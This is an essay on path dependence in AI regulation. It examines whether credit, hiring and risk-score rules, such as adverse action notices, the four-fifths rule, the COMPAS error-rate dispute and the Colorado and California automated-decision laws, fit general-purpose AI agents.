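# Path dependence when rules for narrow scoring systems are stretched to general agents

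## Scoring systems, general agents and the rules written for scores

A scoring system is software that turns a fixed set of facts about a person into a number or class used in one kind of decision. Lenders use credit scores to decide who gets a loan, some employers use hiring scores to sort applicants, and some American courts use risk scores to help decide which defendants wait for trial in jail. Since the 1970s, lawmakers and regulators have built up rules for these decisions. The rules call for lenders to give reasons for refusals, employers to compare how many men and women pass a test, and banks to check their formulas against what borrowers later did.

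Lawmakers, auditors and supervisors now apply many of the rules written for scoring systems to AI agents. A general-purpose model, such as a large language model, is one that its developer trained for no single task. It becomes an agent when someone gives it tools and a goal, and it takes a series of actions with little step-by-step direction. An agent can affect a person's chances of getting a job or a loan without producing a score. Social scientists speak of path dependence when early choices make later alternatives harder to adopt, so that the order of events affects the outcome. Rules for agents may look as they do because scoring systems came first, or because the old rules are good ones. Telling these explanations apart requires some knowledge of the conditions the old rules depended on to work.

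### How a score becomes a decision

In this invented example, a lender knows three facts about every applicant: years in the current job, payments missed in the last two years, and the percentage of the credit limit in use. Its formula starts everyone at 600 points, adds 10 for each year in the job, and subtracts 40 for each missed payment and 1 for each percentage point of the limit in use. An applicant with four years in the job, two missed payments and 60% of the limit in use scores 600 + 40 − 80 − 60 = 500. The lender approves scores of 520 and above, so it refuses this applicant.

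A regulator can see from that sum why the applicant was refused. The two missed payments lowered the score by 80 points, more than anything else did, so they are the main reason. With only one missed payment, the score would have been 540 and the loan would have been approved. The lender can also run all its applicants through the formula and count how many men and how many women pass. Later, it can compare the formula's predictions with what borrowers actually did. If the formula predicts that 8% of borrowers who score between 520 and 560 will default, and 150 out of 1,000 do, the lender knows that the prediction was 7 percentage points too low. This check is incomplete because the lender can't observe whether the people it refused would have repaid.

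Real systems use more facts, and machine learning usually sets the weights. The developer takes past cases with known outcomes, fits a model to most of them and tests it on the rest. Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026), in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, argue that systems built this way are easier to evaluate because there is an obvious thing to measure, the possible inputs have known limits, and a second evaluator with the same data can reproduce the result. Relins and Birks (2026), in *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*, go further, using the case of policing. They argue that a developer can't build a narrow tool without defining a correct answer and collecting labelled examples of it, and that this same work is what lets anyone measure errors and break them down by ethnicity or age. Narrow tools were also slow and expensive to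 build, so there were few enough of them for regulators to keep up. As Relins and Birks concede, none of this made the tools safe, but it did make it possible to find their faults.

### What credit and hiring contributed

The duty to give reasons comes from credit law. The US Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 barred lenders from discriminating by sex or marital status, and amendments in 1976 gave refused applicants a right to the reasons. A lender that refuses credit must send an adverse action notice stating the main reasons, which in the example above are missed payments and heavy use of existing credit. Regulation B, which implements the Act, also set a standard for scoring formulas. To count as statistically sound, a scoring system must be based on data about past applicants, and the lender must validate it by accepted statistical methods and revalidate it periodically. Bank supervisors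 later extended validation to the other models banks rely on. The notice is easy to produce when the lender has a list of factors to draw on, and validation is easy when there is an outcome, such as default, to compare with the prediction.

The hiring rule began with a case about education and test requirements, not software. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), an opinion from the part of the US Justice Department that advises the government on law, gives the history. Duke Power required a high-school education or a pass in a general intelligence test. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the Supreme Court held that Title VII of the Civil Rights Act forbade such requirements if they fell harder on Black applicants and had no significant relation to job performance, even if the employer meant no harm. Lawyers call this kind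 of unequal effect disparate impact, or adverse impact.

Seven years later the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) and three other federal bodies issued common guidance on it, *Adoption by Four Agencies of Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (1978). The best-known part is the four-fifths rule, which the Code of Federal Regulations (2010) states in terms of selection rates. If an employer hires 30 of 100 male applicants and 21 of 100 female applicants, the rates are 30% and 21%, and the impact ratio is 21/30, or 0.7. Because that is below four-fifths (0.8), the agencies treat it as evidence of adverse impact, and the employer has to show that the procedure is valid for the job. The agencies look first at the selection process as a whole and usually examine its components only if the whole shows a disparity.

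The rule needs only a count of who applied and who was selected. Both a height requirement and an interview produce such a count. The rule is therefore easier to apply to new technology than the adverse action notice is. The EEOC (2025) applied the same framework to algorithmic hiring tools in an archived question-and-answer document, reasoning that they are "selection procedures" when an employer uses them to hire, promote or fire.

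The rule's future in the United States is uncertain. In June 2026 the Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the Guidelines are unconstitutional because they allow liability for unequal effects alone and so push employers to consider race to avoid it. National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) notes that the opinion leaves Title VII unchanged and that private and state-law claims survive. The EEOC has since moved to rescind its version. According to the National Law Review, the EEOC's agenda projected final action in November 2026, which would not affect how the other agencies read their versions.

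### The COMPAS dispute

A different test, which came from criminal justice, compares a system's mistakes across groups. COMPAS, made by the company Northpointe, estimates the risk that a defendant will commit another crime. The newsroom ProPublica reported in 2016 that the score draws on 137 questions, which defendants answer or officials fill in from criminal records, and that Northpointe did not publish the calculation. Scores of 1 to 4 are labelled low risk, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high.

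ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* sets out what its reporters did. They obtained the scores of people whom Broward County, Florida, had assessed in 2013 and 2014, matched them by name and date of birth to criminal records, and checked who faced a new charge within two years. They counted medium and high scores together as "higher risk". For Black and white defendants the counts came out like this:

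| | Black defendants | White defendants |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Did not reoffend, but had a higher-risk score | 805 of 1,795 (45%) | 349 of 1,488 (23%) |
| Reoffended, but had a low-risk score | 532 of 1,901 (28%) | 461 of 966 (48%) |
| Had a higher-risk score and did reoffend | 1,369 of 2,174 (63%) | 505 of 854 (59%) |

ProPublica based its charge of bias on the first two rows. Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have been labelled higher risk. Northpointe's defence relied, in effect, on the last row, which shows that the label meant about the same thing for both groups. Other critics of ProPublica's analysis replied that the score was equally calibrated, meaning that people with the same score reoffend at the same rate whatever their group. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, reanalysed the Broward data and found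 that both sides were right on their own terms, because COMPAS was approximately calibrated but had unequal error rates. The error rates stayed unequal when she raised the cut-off from 4 to 7, as some critics had wanted.

The conflict comes from arithmetic. Suppose two groups have 100 people each, and 50 people in group A and 20 in group B will reoffend (this share is the base rate). In each group, a tool flags 60% of the people who will reoffend, and 60% of the people it flags do reoffend. In group A, it correctly flags 30 people. Since they are 60% of everyone flagged, it flags 50 people in total, and 20 of those are false alarms. The false positive rate is therefore 20 out of the 50 people who will not reoffend, or 40%. In group B, the tool correctly flags 12 people and flags 20 in total, so there are 8 false alarms among the 80 people who will not reoffend, or 10%. A person who will not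 reoffend is four times as likely to be flagged in group A as in group B, even though flagged people reoffend at the same rate in both groups.

If the tool were required to have a 40% false positive rate in both groups, it would flag 32 harmless people in group B along with the 12 reoffenders. Only 27% of the people flagged in group B would go on to reoffend, compared with 60% in group A. A judge who knew this would have good reason to read the same label differently depending on the defendant's group.

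Chouldechova puts the general relation in one line:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Here p is the base rate, PPV is the share of flagged people who reoffend, and FPR and FNR are the false positive and false negative rates. If PPV is equal across two groups and p is not, the two error rates cannot both be equal. In the Broward data, p was 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white ones. Those figures need some caution because *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (Barenstein, 2019) reported an important error in the two-year files ProPublica compiled, but the equation holds for any two unequal base rates.

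Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a companion result for scores without a cut-off. A score that is calibrated within each group can have the same average for reoffenders in both groups, and the same average for non-reoffenders in both groups, only if the base rates are equal or prediction is perfect. COMPAS was far from perfect, since in ProPublica's analysis it correctly ranked the risk of two random defendants about 64% of the time. The theorem also applies to scores assigned by people, so replacing the software with a judge's estimates would not have solved the problem. But it assumes that each person is assigned a risk level and turns out to be a positive or a negative case, and an auditor needs both to compare error rates.

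### From ProPublica to Colorado

Hadfield (2026) writes in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* that the ProPublica story set off "both regulatory and research agendas". The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect in May 2018 and gave people subject to automated decisions a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". In 2021 New York City passed Local Law 144, which requires bias audits of automated hiring tools, and the European Commission proposed the AI Act, which was modeled on product safety law and focused on particular uses. The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 forced late additions to the Act on general-purpose models before the EU adopted it in 2024. Colorado passed its law on "high-risk" AI systems the same year, when legislators could already see what language models did. By the middle of 2025 state legislators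 across the United States had introduced more than 1,000 AI bills, and Hadfield notes that many of them were still about algorithmic bias. Path dependence would predict that persistence, but so would continuing bias in hiring and lending.

### What an agent does differently

The model inside an agent learned by predicting missing words in very large amounts of text, and nobody trained it to pick warehouse staff or price loans. To turn it into an agent, a deployer (the firm using the system) connects it to software that supplies a goal in ordinary language and a set of tools, such as email or a web browser. The model generates a step, such as searching the inbox for "forklift". The software runs the search and adds the result to the model's input. The cycle repeats until the task is finished or something stops it.

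The lender's formula took in three facts, while an agent with a mailbox takes in whatever people send, including CVs, questions, complaints and photographs in email signatures. It can respond by writing, booking, searching, waiting or doing nothing, and any of these may matter to the person who wrote to it. Its behaviour also depends on how the deployer sets it up. The same model may treat applicants differently when its instructions stress speed, or when it can look people up on the web, so the developer's tests of the model are weak evidence of how the agent will behave at the firm that uses it. A new use also requires no new data collection. Relins and Birks put the marginal cost of another application at the cost of writing a prompt.

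They conclude that nobody can measure accuracy when the possible outputs are unbounded, or break bias down by group when the output is free text. This seems too strong for an agent. Some of what it does is easy to measure, such as whom it invited and how long it took to answer, and an auditor can compare those measurements across groups. The claim is much more convincing for the content of what the agent wrote.

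A firm can also use a general-purpose model as a scoring system, for example by asking a language model to rate each CV from 1 to 10 and interviewing everyone above 7. This counts as a scoring system for most of the rules, though its factors are much harder to list. How well the rules fit depends more on how a firm uses a model than on what kind of model it is. Wang and colleagues therefore argue for regulating uses and their effects, because the only features that all uses of a model share are technical ones, such as its size, which are poor proxies for harm. Hadfield partly disagrees. She thinks governments must also be able to see the underlying models, much as they regulate electricity as well as the appliances that run on it, and she proposes a national register of the most advanced models.

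Confusion between the two kinds of system already appears in draft legislation. Wang and colleagues cite a New Mexico bill, HB 60, that defines AI to include systems that generate "content" but calls for disclosure of the "factors in the data" behind an output. A lender that applies a formula to three facts could comply quickly, but it is hard to say what the developer of a language model would disclose.

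### An agent fills a warehouse job

Suppose a firm needs a warehouse worker. It gives an agent access to its mailbox, calendar and applicant files, as well as the web, and tells it to fill the job. The agent writes an advert, places it on sites it chooses, and answers questions from prospective applicants. It reads all 200 applications it receives, asks some applicants for further documents, and books 12 interviews, without ever producing a score.

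The sorting may have happened at almost any stage. People who do not visit the sites where the advert ran are not among the 200. Someone who asked about night shifts and got a discouraging answer may have given up. An applicant who had to find a forklift certificate by Friday faced a requirement that others did not, and perhaps nobody at the firm knows the agent set it. The firm has a selection rate, 12 out of 200 or 6%, and can break it down by sex or race if it has that information about its applicants. For the other 188, it has no rating and no list of factors with points attached, though it may have a log of what the agent did.

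A rejected applicant who wanted to sue for disparate impact would have early difficulty identifying the practice to challenge. According to the Office of Legal Counsel, Title VII requires the claimant to show that "a particular employment practice" caused the disparity. In *Griggs*, the practices were a diploma requirement and a test. Here the practice could be the choice of websites, the answers about shifts, the requests for documents, the selection of the 12, or the decision to hand the whole job to an agent.

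## What path dependence means and how to tell it from sound precedent

The rejected warehouse applicant has trouble naming a practice to challenge, which suggests that disparate-impact law fits agents badly. Lawmakers may keep an ill-fitting rule because changing it would be too burdensome, which is path dependence, or because they know of nothing better, which is not.

Social scientists use "path dependence" in a broad and a narrow sense, which Pierson (2000) tries to keep apart in *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics*. In the broad sense, earlier events affect later ones, which is true of nearly everything. In the narrow sense, each step in one direction makes another step in that direction more likely, because switching to a once-plausible alternative keeps getting harder. Economists call this increasing returns. Pierson adopts the narrow sense, which is more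 useful for judging rules because someone can check whether switching became harder.

### How an early lead becomes permanent

The idea comes from economists who studied technology. Arthur (1989), in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, imagined people choosing between two technologies that both become more valuable as more people adopt them. The economists Liebowitz and Margolis (1998), in *Path Dependence*, reproduce the payoffs, some of which are:

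| Previous adopters of the technology | 0 | 10 | 30 | 50 | 100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Payoff from A | 10 | 11 | 13 | 15 | 20 |
| Payoff from B | 4 | 7 | 13 | 19 | 34 |

The first person takes A because it gives 10 and B gives only 4. That makes A slightly better for the next person, who also takes it, as does everyone after. Once 100 people have adopted A, each gets 20, but each would have got 34 if they had all adopted B. Each person made the best choice given what the others had already done. Arthur concluded that chance events can lock an economy into an inferior technology, and that ordinary taxes and subsidies may not get it out.

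The most famous example is the typewriter keyboard. David (1985) argued in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* that typists were stuck with an inferior layout because nobody learned the rival Dvorak layout while Dvorak machines were scarce, and the machines stayed scarce because nobody learned to use them. Railway gauges are a less disputed example. According to *Path Dependence*, on the economic history site EH.Net, new railways nearly always adopted the gauge of the lines they connected to, even when their engineers preferred another.

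Pierson borrows four sources of increasing returns from Arthur and finds them in politics too. Suppose a state requires employers to audit their hiring software. Auditors pay to build the statistical tools (set-up costs), and after a few years they and the regulator are quicker at the work (learning). When a second state drafts a law, national employers lobby for the same audit so they need only one (coordination). Consultants who expect a third state to adopt the audit train more staff in the method, which makes it easier for that state to do so (expectations).

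Pierson argues that path dependence is often stronger in politics than in markets. Citizens can't opt out of a statute they dislike the way an unhappy employee can look for another job. Politics has no equivalent of prices to show that a policy is failing. Politicians have short time horizons, legislative procedure usually favours the status quo, and people in authority can use their power to rewrite the rules to their own advantage.

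### What an urn can and can't explain

Arthur and Pierson both illustrate the process with an urn that initially holds one red ball and one black ball. Someone draws a ball at random, returns it with another of the same colour, and repeats. The chance of red on the first draw is 1/2. After a red draw the urn holds two red balls and one black, so the chance of red rises to 2/3, and after a second red draw it rises to 3/4.

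Each new ball changes the shares less as the urn fills. The first red draw moves red's share from 50% to 67%, but one more red ball in an urn with 500 of each colour moves it only from 50% to 50.05%. The share therefore settles down, at a level that depends mostly on the early draws. The blog post *From Polya urns to the OK Corral* (2010) explains that the long-run share follows a beta distribution that depends on the starting balls. With one of each colour, every share from 0 to 100% is equally likely, so nobody can predict the result at the start. After a first red draw, the probability density of a long-run red share x becomes 2x, which gives red a 3/4 chance of ending in the majority.

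Page (2006), in *Path Dependence*, points out that the urn leaves out the order of events, which most historians care about. Drawing red, red, red, black has a probability of 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × 1/5, or 1/20. Drawing black, red, red, red has a probability of 1/2 × 1/3 × 2/4 × 3/5, which is also 1/20. Both sequences leave four red balls and two black ones, so the urn behaves identically from then on. But the claim that rules for agents look as they do because scoring systems came first is about order, so it needs historical evidence that the urn can't supply.

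Page also shows that increasing returns are neither necessary nor sufficient for history to have lasting effects. A constraint can be enough to start such effects. During the Second World War, wage controls stopped American firms from raising pay but allowed them to add benefits, which helped establish employer health insurance.

Legislators choose which statutes to copy, sometimes after seeing how a law worked elsewhere, and they can write something no other state has. An urn model in which each new statute is a ball in the colour of an earlier one, drawn at random, leaves out that choice and never produces a third colour. Legislators also repeal laws. *Regulating Complex and Uncertain AI Technologies* (2025), an article from the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a think tank, describes the British law of 1865 that required someone to walk ahead of every road locomotive with a red flag.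 Parliament repealed it in 1896, and Vermont repealed its own version after two years. A statute can also provoke opposition that makes the next one less likely. Page models this with an urn that gains a ball of the opposite colour after each draw, so that the shares always tend towards half and half.

Some direct evidence on copying comes from Bruce Kobayashi and Larry Ribstein's study of American states' statutes on limited liability companies. Liebowitz and Margolis report that the statutes tended strongly towards uniformity, but the first version of a provision was not especially likely to become the standard one. So if twenty states pass similar AI laws, their similarity alone doesn't show that the first state locked in the others.

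### Precedent and the order of decisions

Courts are a clearer case than legislatures because they have a duty to consider earlier decisions. Hathaway (2001), in *Path Dependence in the Law*, argues that following precedent makes the common law path-dependent in three ways. Each ruling makes similar rulings more likely. Doctrine changes in bursts, but each change starts from the doctrine earlier courts left behind. And because courts and other actors choose between competing alternatives one after another, the order of their decisions can affect the result.

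Sequence can matter even if nobody's opinion changes. A legislature faced with agents can apply an old rule to them (extension), exclude them from it (carve-out) or add a new rule beside it (layering). Suppose three legislators rank these options as follows:

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Legislator 1 | Extension | Carve-out | Layering |
| Legislator 2 | Carve-out | Layering | Extension |
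| Legislator 3 | Layering | Extension | Carve-out |

By two votes to one, extension beats carve-out, carve-out beats layering, and layering beats extension. If the first vote is between extension and carve-out, extension wins and then loses to layering. If the first vote is between carve-out and layering, carve-out wins and then loses to extension. Whichever option enters last wins, so whoever sets the agenda has a lot of power.

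Precedent is still useful. The chapter *The Path Dependence of the Law* gives the usual defence, that precedent restrains judges with unusual preferences and lets people predict the consequences of what they do. It also describes a less obvious drawback, that judges who see nothing new in a case have less need to justify their decisions and so may be slower to notice that conditions have changed. An agency that classifies an agent as a "selection procedure" could make the same mistake. Hathaway proposes that courts consider relaxing precedent where path dependence is likely to be especially harmful. How far they can relax it depends partly on how many other parts of the law rest on the approach in question, which Bell calls embeddedness in *Path Dependence and Legal Development*.

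### How rules change while staying on the books

An old rule can change a lot without anyone replacing it. Wolfgang Streeck and Kathleen Thelen, who study political institutions, described several ways this happens in 2005. In layering, lawmakers add new rules that gradually alter how the old ones work. In drift, the text stays the same while circumstances change, so the rule does less of its original job. In conversion, officials use an old rule for a new purpose. In displacement, a rival rule that began at the margins slowly takes over.

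These processes help predict what extension, carve-outs and layering will lead to. Extension may change very little, as when the EEOC applied its existing test for unequal selection rates to hiring software. It starts to become conversion if officials use a rule about the factors in a credit formula to police what an agent writes in its emails. A carve-out makes drift more likely. If a statute on hiring software excludes chatbots, and employers then move their screening to chatbots, the statute covers less hiring every year although nobody has amended it. The EU's late additions to the AI Act on general-purpose models are an example of layering, which would become displacement if the added rules largely took over from the original ones.

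### When persistence is a mistake

All of this explains how a rule can last, but it doesn't show that anyone was wrong to keep it. That is the main objection Liebowitz and Margolis (1995) raise in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*. In first-degree path dependence, the choice does no harm. Someone who happens to part their hair on the left one morning may do so for life and lose nothing by it. In second-degree path dependence, people may regret a choice, but they made no error if they couldn't have known better. Buyers of VHS video recorders would have been in this position if the rival Beta format had later turned out better. Liebowitz and Margolis think both kinds are common. Only third-degree path dependence involves a real error, and it requires that a better option was known and feasible, then or later, and that people still failed to take it. If getting everyone to switch would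 cost more than the benefit, staying put is the right decision.

They doubt that markets make many errors of this kind. In Arthur's example, the owner of technology B could sell it cheaply to early adopters and make the money back later, and buyers who expected 100 adopters would choose B from the start. The evidence for the keyboard story is also weak. Liebowitz and Margolis found that August Dvorak himself had supervised the US Navy study usually cited in favour of his layout, and that other studies found little or no advantage. *Lock-in, path dependence, and the internationalization of QWERTY* (Kay, 2013) goes further, concluding that QWERTY and its foreign variants were highly efficient adaptations to their users' needs.

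Statutes are different because nobody owns a better one and can sell it at a discount to the first few states. Liebowitz and Margolis admit they are "less sanguine" about law that develops out of earlier law. Pierson adds that scholars can explain why a society took one direction without showing that anyone could have known better. That seems right for historians, but a critic who says lawmakers should have chosen differently does have to show that someone could have known better.

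### Four questions to ask of an inherited rule

The objection can be turned into a test with four parts.

1. **Was the rule inherited?** Someone must have taken it from earlier rules for scoring systems. Similar wording is weak evidence, since two legislatures can reach the same answer to the same problem. Drafting records and copied definitions are stronger.
2. **Does it misfit?** Inconvenience isn't enough. A rule misfits an agent if firms can't comply with it, or if they can comply in full without achieving what the rule is for.
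3. **Was a better option available?** It has to be a specific option, and its costs include the cost of administering it. Dates matter too. An option that nobody had thought of in 2021 is no criticism of a law drafted in 2021, though it may be a criticism of keeping that law in 2026.
4. **What made switching costly?** Possible answers include money already spent on compliance, other laws that rely on the same definition, and an agency budget with no room for a second kind of expert.

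We can tell whether there is path dependence from the questions about inheritance and switching costs, and whether it did any harm from those about misfit and alternatives. An inherited rule that fits is sound precedent, however hard it would be to change. If a rule fits badly and nobody has a better one, lawmakers may regret it but haven't made a mistake by keeping it. If a better option exists and switching would be easy, path dependence is the wrong explanation, and lobbying, ignorance or a disagreement about values is more likely.

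### The case that the old rules misfit

Wang and colleagues make the most developed argument about misfit. They identify four differences between task-specific and general-purpose AI, starting with the range of uses. Software that scores job applicants, borrowers or tenants always helps someone make a decision about a person, so the same demands for notice and fair treatment suit all of it. A general-purpose model can do that too, but it can also write children's stories, draft legal documents and produce code. These uses raise worries about unsuitable content, invented facts and security flaws, and a single rule for the model has to leave out most of what matters in each case.

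General-purpose models are also harder to evaluate, and responsibility for them is harder to assign because several firms may have shaped the product. They also involve different areas of law. Models that generate text, images and voices raise problems of copyright, defamation and fraud, and they might help someone build a biological weapon. Each problem has its own legal tradition and specialists, and an expert on hiring discrimination won't know how to assess a pathogen.

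Wang and colleagues recommend that regulators target uses of a model and their effects. Regulators should rely on a model's technical features only as a last resort, when rules that ignore the technology are impractical, the risk is severe, plausible and attributable to the technology, and the benefits exceed the harms. A threshold based on the amount of computing used in training, for example, could miss a small bot that spreads misinformation and catch a harmless climate model. They list a required filter against sexual images of real people made without their consent as one possible exception.

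They also want regulators to look at the whole chain of events that leads to a harm. Someone planning a biological attack needs an idea, genetic data, a live organism, and the means to grow, test and release it. A model might shorten the early steps, but the attacker still has to obtain materials and a laboratory. Governments can screen purchases and license researchers at those points, whatever the attacker learned from a model.

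Wang and colleagues base their warning about technical definitions on an example from farming. EU legislation on genetically modified organisms targeted crops altered with recombinant DNA technology, which joins pieces of DNA in the laboratory. According to Wang and colleagues, seed producers responded by turning to mutagenesis, which uses chemicals or radiation to cause random genetic changes. The producers could still create crops with commercially useful traits, and the risks to food safety and the environment may have been at least as great. A law that applied only to "large language models" could similarly push employers to use hiring software built in some other way. However, the crop law was written for a new technology, so the example is a better argument against careless layering than against extending old rules.

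Of the four questions, Wang and colleagues answer the one about misfit best. They outline alternatives but don't estimate what those would cost to run. They attribute much of the confusion to a failure to distinguish the two kinds of system, which is a different diagnosis from path dependence, because a legislature can clear up a confusion in its next bill but can't remove switching costs that way. Their preference for regulating uses would also leave much of the old law in place, because they accept that an employer who hires with a general-purpose model raises the same concerns as one who uses a scoring system.

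### The case against new regimes

Other writers would only adapt existing law. Wang and colleagues cite Jack Corrigan and Owen Daniels's 2024 article, *Don't Reinvent the Wheel to Govern AI*. There is a good argument for this position. Laws against discrimination, fraud and negligence are mostly about what one party did to another, and the tool makes little difference. Courts already have decades of cases to work from. A new statute has to define "agent" while the products are still changing quickly, and auditors, consultants and officials soon have a stake in keeping that definition. If early choices are as hard to reverse as Pierson thinks, a hasty new regime could leave later lawmakers stuck with bad rules.

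AEI also argues for restraint, but from the opposite premise. It accepts that the old approach fits badly, and says policymakers are relying on their understanding of older big-data tools instead of understanding generative AI. It compares this to the red-flag law, which kept vehicles at walking pace, guarded against a danger more typical of horses, and left people unprepared for fast traffic once it was gone. AEI says many more people were harmed as a result, but gives no figures. The law is also an awkward example of stretching an old rule, because Parliament wrote it specifically for locomotives. In its other, closer example, AEI argues that the EU discouraged investment in rival fibre and cable networks by applying rules meant for telephone monopolies to broadband.

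Waiting also has drawbacks, because firms can already use agents to screen applicants while regulators learn from experience. The people those firms reject have only the protection of existing law, which may do little for the rejected warehouse applicant.

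## The automated decision as a legal category

Most laws written for scoring systems can help the rejected warehouse applicant only if software made the decision or counted for enough in it. This is fairly easy to check with a credit score, because the lender refused someone and either used the score or didn't. Legislators have argued mainly about how much the score has to matter. Four jurisdictions have given five different answers, two of them from Colorado, which revised its first.

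### When a score is itself a decision

The European Union's rule is the narrowest as written. Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal effects for them or affects them to a similar degree, with exceptions for some contracts, explicit consent and specific laws. A bank that has a loan officer make the final decision could argue that the decision was not "solely" automated, however closely the officer followed the score.

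SCHUFA, a German credit agency, made a related argument after a bank saw a woman's SCHUFA score and refused her a loan. She asked the agency how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method but kept the weights secret, arguing that the bank had made the decision and SCHUFA had only supplied information. The Court of Justice of the European Union rejected this argument in December 2023. It held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to lend. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led to refusal almost every time. The Court of Justice also saw a gap in protection, because if the bank alone had made the decision, the woman would have had to ask the bank for the logic behind the score, which the bank didn't know.

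The ruling treats the software's output, which had settled the matter, as the decision, rather than the loan officer's later action. This works well when one company passes a single score to another. It is much less clear how a court would apply the ruling to an agent's several hundred emails and web searches, none of which settled the matter alone.

### How much help counts

New York City's Local Law 144 covers hiring software that issues "simplified output", such as a score, classification or recommendation, and that an employer uses to "substantially assist or replace" its own discretion. The city's rules define the second phrase narrowly, limiting it to cases where the employer relies on the output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. The software is covered if an employer weights its score at 40% and two interviews at 30% each,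 but not if the employer lowers the score's weight to 30% and raises one interview's to 40%.

California's rules on automated decisions, which take effect in January 2027, cover technology that processes personal information and uses computation to "replace or substantially replace" human decision-making. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, calls this a relatively high bar. The rules apply only if a business uses the output to make a decision without human involvement. A person counts as involved if they know how to interpret the output, review it along with any other relevant information, and have the authority to change the result. The agency's November 2024 draft also covered technology used to "execute a decision" or "substantially facilitate" a human one. The agency dropped both phrases after business groups complained that the definition was too broad, although "execute a decision"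 would have fit agents well.

### Colorado writes its law twice

Colorado's first law, SB 24-205, applied to AI systems that made a consequential decision or were a "substantial factor" in one. To count as a substantial factor, a system's output only had to assist the decision and be capable of altering it. According to LawFuel's *Colorado's AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado's AI Act* (2026), the law required risk management programmes, yearly impact assessments and reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. Governor Jared Polis signed the bill in May 2024 despite reservations. Legislators failed to agree on a rewrite in a special session in August 2025 and postponed the start from February to June 2026.

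The Colorado law never took effect. Elon Musk's xAI sued to stop it on 9 April 2026, and the US Justice Department intervened. A federal court temporarily blocked enforcement on 27 April, as Scace (2026) reports in *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*. Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape* notes that Attorney General Phil Weiser confirmed he would not enforce the law that summer. Digital Policy Alert's *Colorado General Assembly adopted Bill concerning the use of automated decision-making technology* dates the replacement bill, SB 26-189, to 1 May, its passage to 12 May and the governor's signature to 14 May. The lawsuit continued after the law was replaced, and Mills (2026), in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*, described it as still under way in October.

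The new law, Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Davis Polk's *Colorado repeals and replaces landmark AI Act* explains that it drops the duty of care, the risk programmes and the impact assessments, and focuses on telling people when software has counted against them. The law applies to technology that "materially influences" a consequential decision in education, employment, housing, finance, insurance, health care or essential government services. The software's output must be more than a trivial ("de minimis") factor in the decision and must affect the outcome, for example by ranking people or constraining the options.

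Lawyers disagree about whether this is stricter than the 2024 test. Mondaq's *The Colorado AI Policy Work Group Proposes an Updated Framework* describes the state working group's phrase as a higher bar for coverage. The law firm Mintz thinks it extends the law's reach, according to PYMNTS's *Colorado Refines, Rather Than Retreats From, AI Regulation* (2026). The wording favours the first reading, because it's harder to show that an output altered a decision than that it could have. But Mintz is right that Colorado's test covers more than California's, since an employer can't avoid it just by keeping a human reviewer.

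### The argument over "de minimis"

In August 2026 the Attorney General's office asked the public to choose between two meanings of "de minimis". The first option in Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) defines a factor as de minimis only if its effect on the outcome is trifling or incidental. The second defines it as de minimis if it isn't a "substantial factor", which may be the case when other information played a significantly larger role. If an employer gives a software ranking 15% of the weight and an interview 85%, the first option would probably cover the ranking, because 15% is hardly trifling, but the second probably wouldn't.

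The second option in the draft rules revives "substantial factor", a phrase that legislators had repealed three months earlier, but gives it nearly the opposite effect. The 2024 law used the phrase to cover any output that helped with a decision and could have altered it, while the draft rules use it to exclude many outputs that other evidence outweighs.

Under both options, officials will presume that software influenced a decision about a person if two conditions are met. The decision must agree with a score, ranking or other inference that the software produced about that person, and the decision-maker must have either seen that output or worked from information the software had screened using it. The employer can rebut the presumption, for instance with evidence that the decision-maker independently reviewed other substantial information. Fisher Phillips' *Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook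 for AI-Assisted Hiring and Employment Decisions* (2026) tells employers to expect the law to cover any tool that ranks or scores people.

Business groups like the second option and dislike the presumption. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, written for the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) welcomed the office's adoption of the second option in a revised draft of 6 October. He objected that the presumption confuses correlation with causation, because it catches a trained reviewer who reaches the software's conclusion independently. The statistical point is sound, since a tool and a recruiter that each reject 80% of applicants will agree about 68% of them even if their choices are unrelated. But the presumption applies only if the output reached the recruiter, either directly or by screening what the recruiter saw. The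 employer also has the records of how the recruiter decided, so asking the employer to produce them seems fair.

Crenshaw also asked for at least twelve months between the final rules and the first obligations. The Attorney General has to adopt the final rules by 1 January 2027, the day the law takes effect, and Crenshaw expected them only shortly before. Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window* reports that technology and banking groups made similar complaints about timing at a hearing on 26 October. On the consumer side, the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) and two other organisations called the draft a positive step in their comments but identified provisions that deployers could use to evade responsibility.

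### Where the wording came from

Colorado's drafters built on existing legal text. Adams, Bogen and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Technologies of our Time*, a handbook from the policy programme Aspen Digital, trace legal definitions of AI to their sources and sort them into four families. Drawing on interviews with legislative staff and other policy drafters, they report that drafters often reuse definitions whole, edit them lightly or combine them, even for laws with very different goals. Drafters often can't see which assumptions they inherit with the text.

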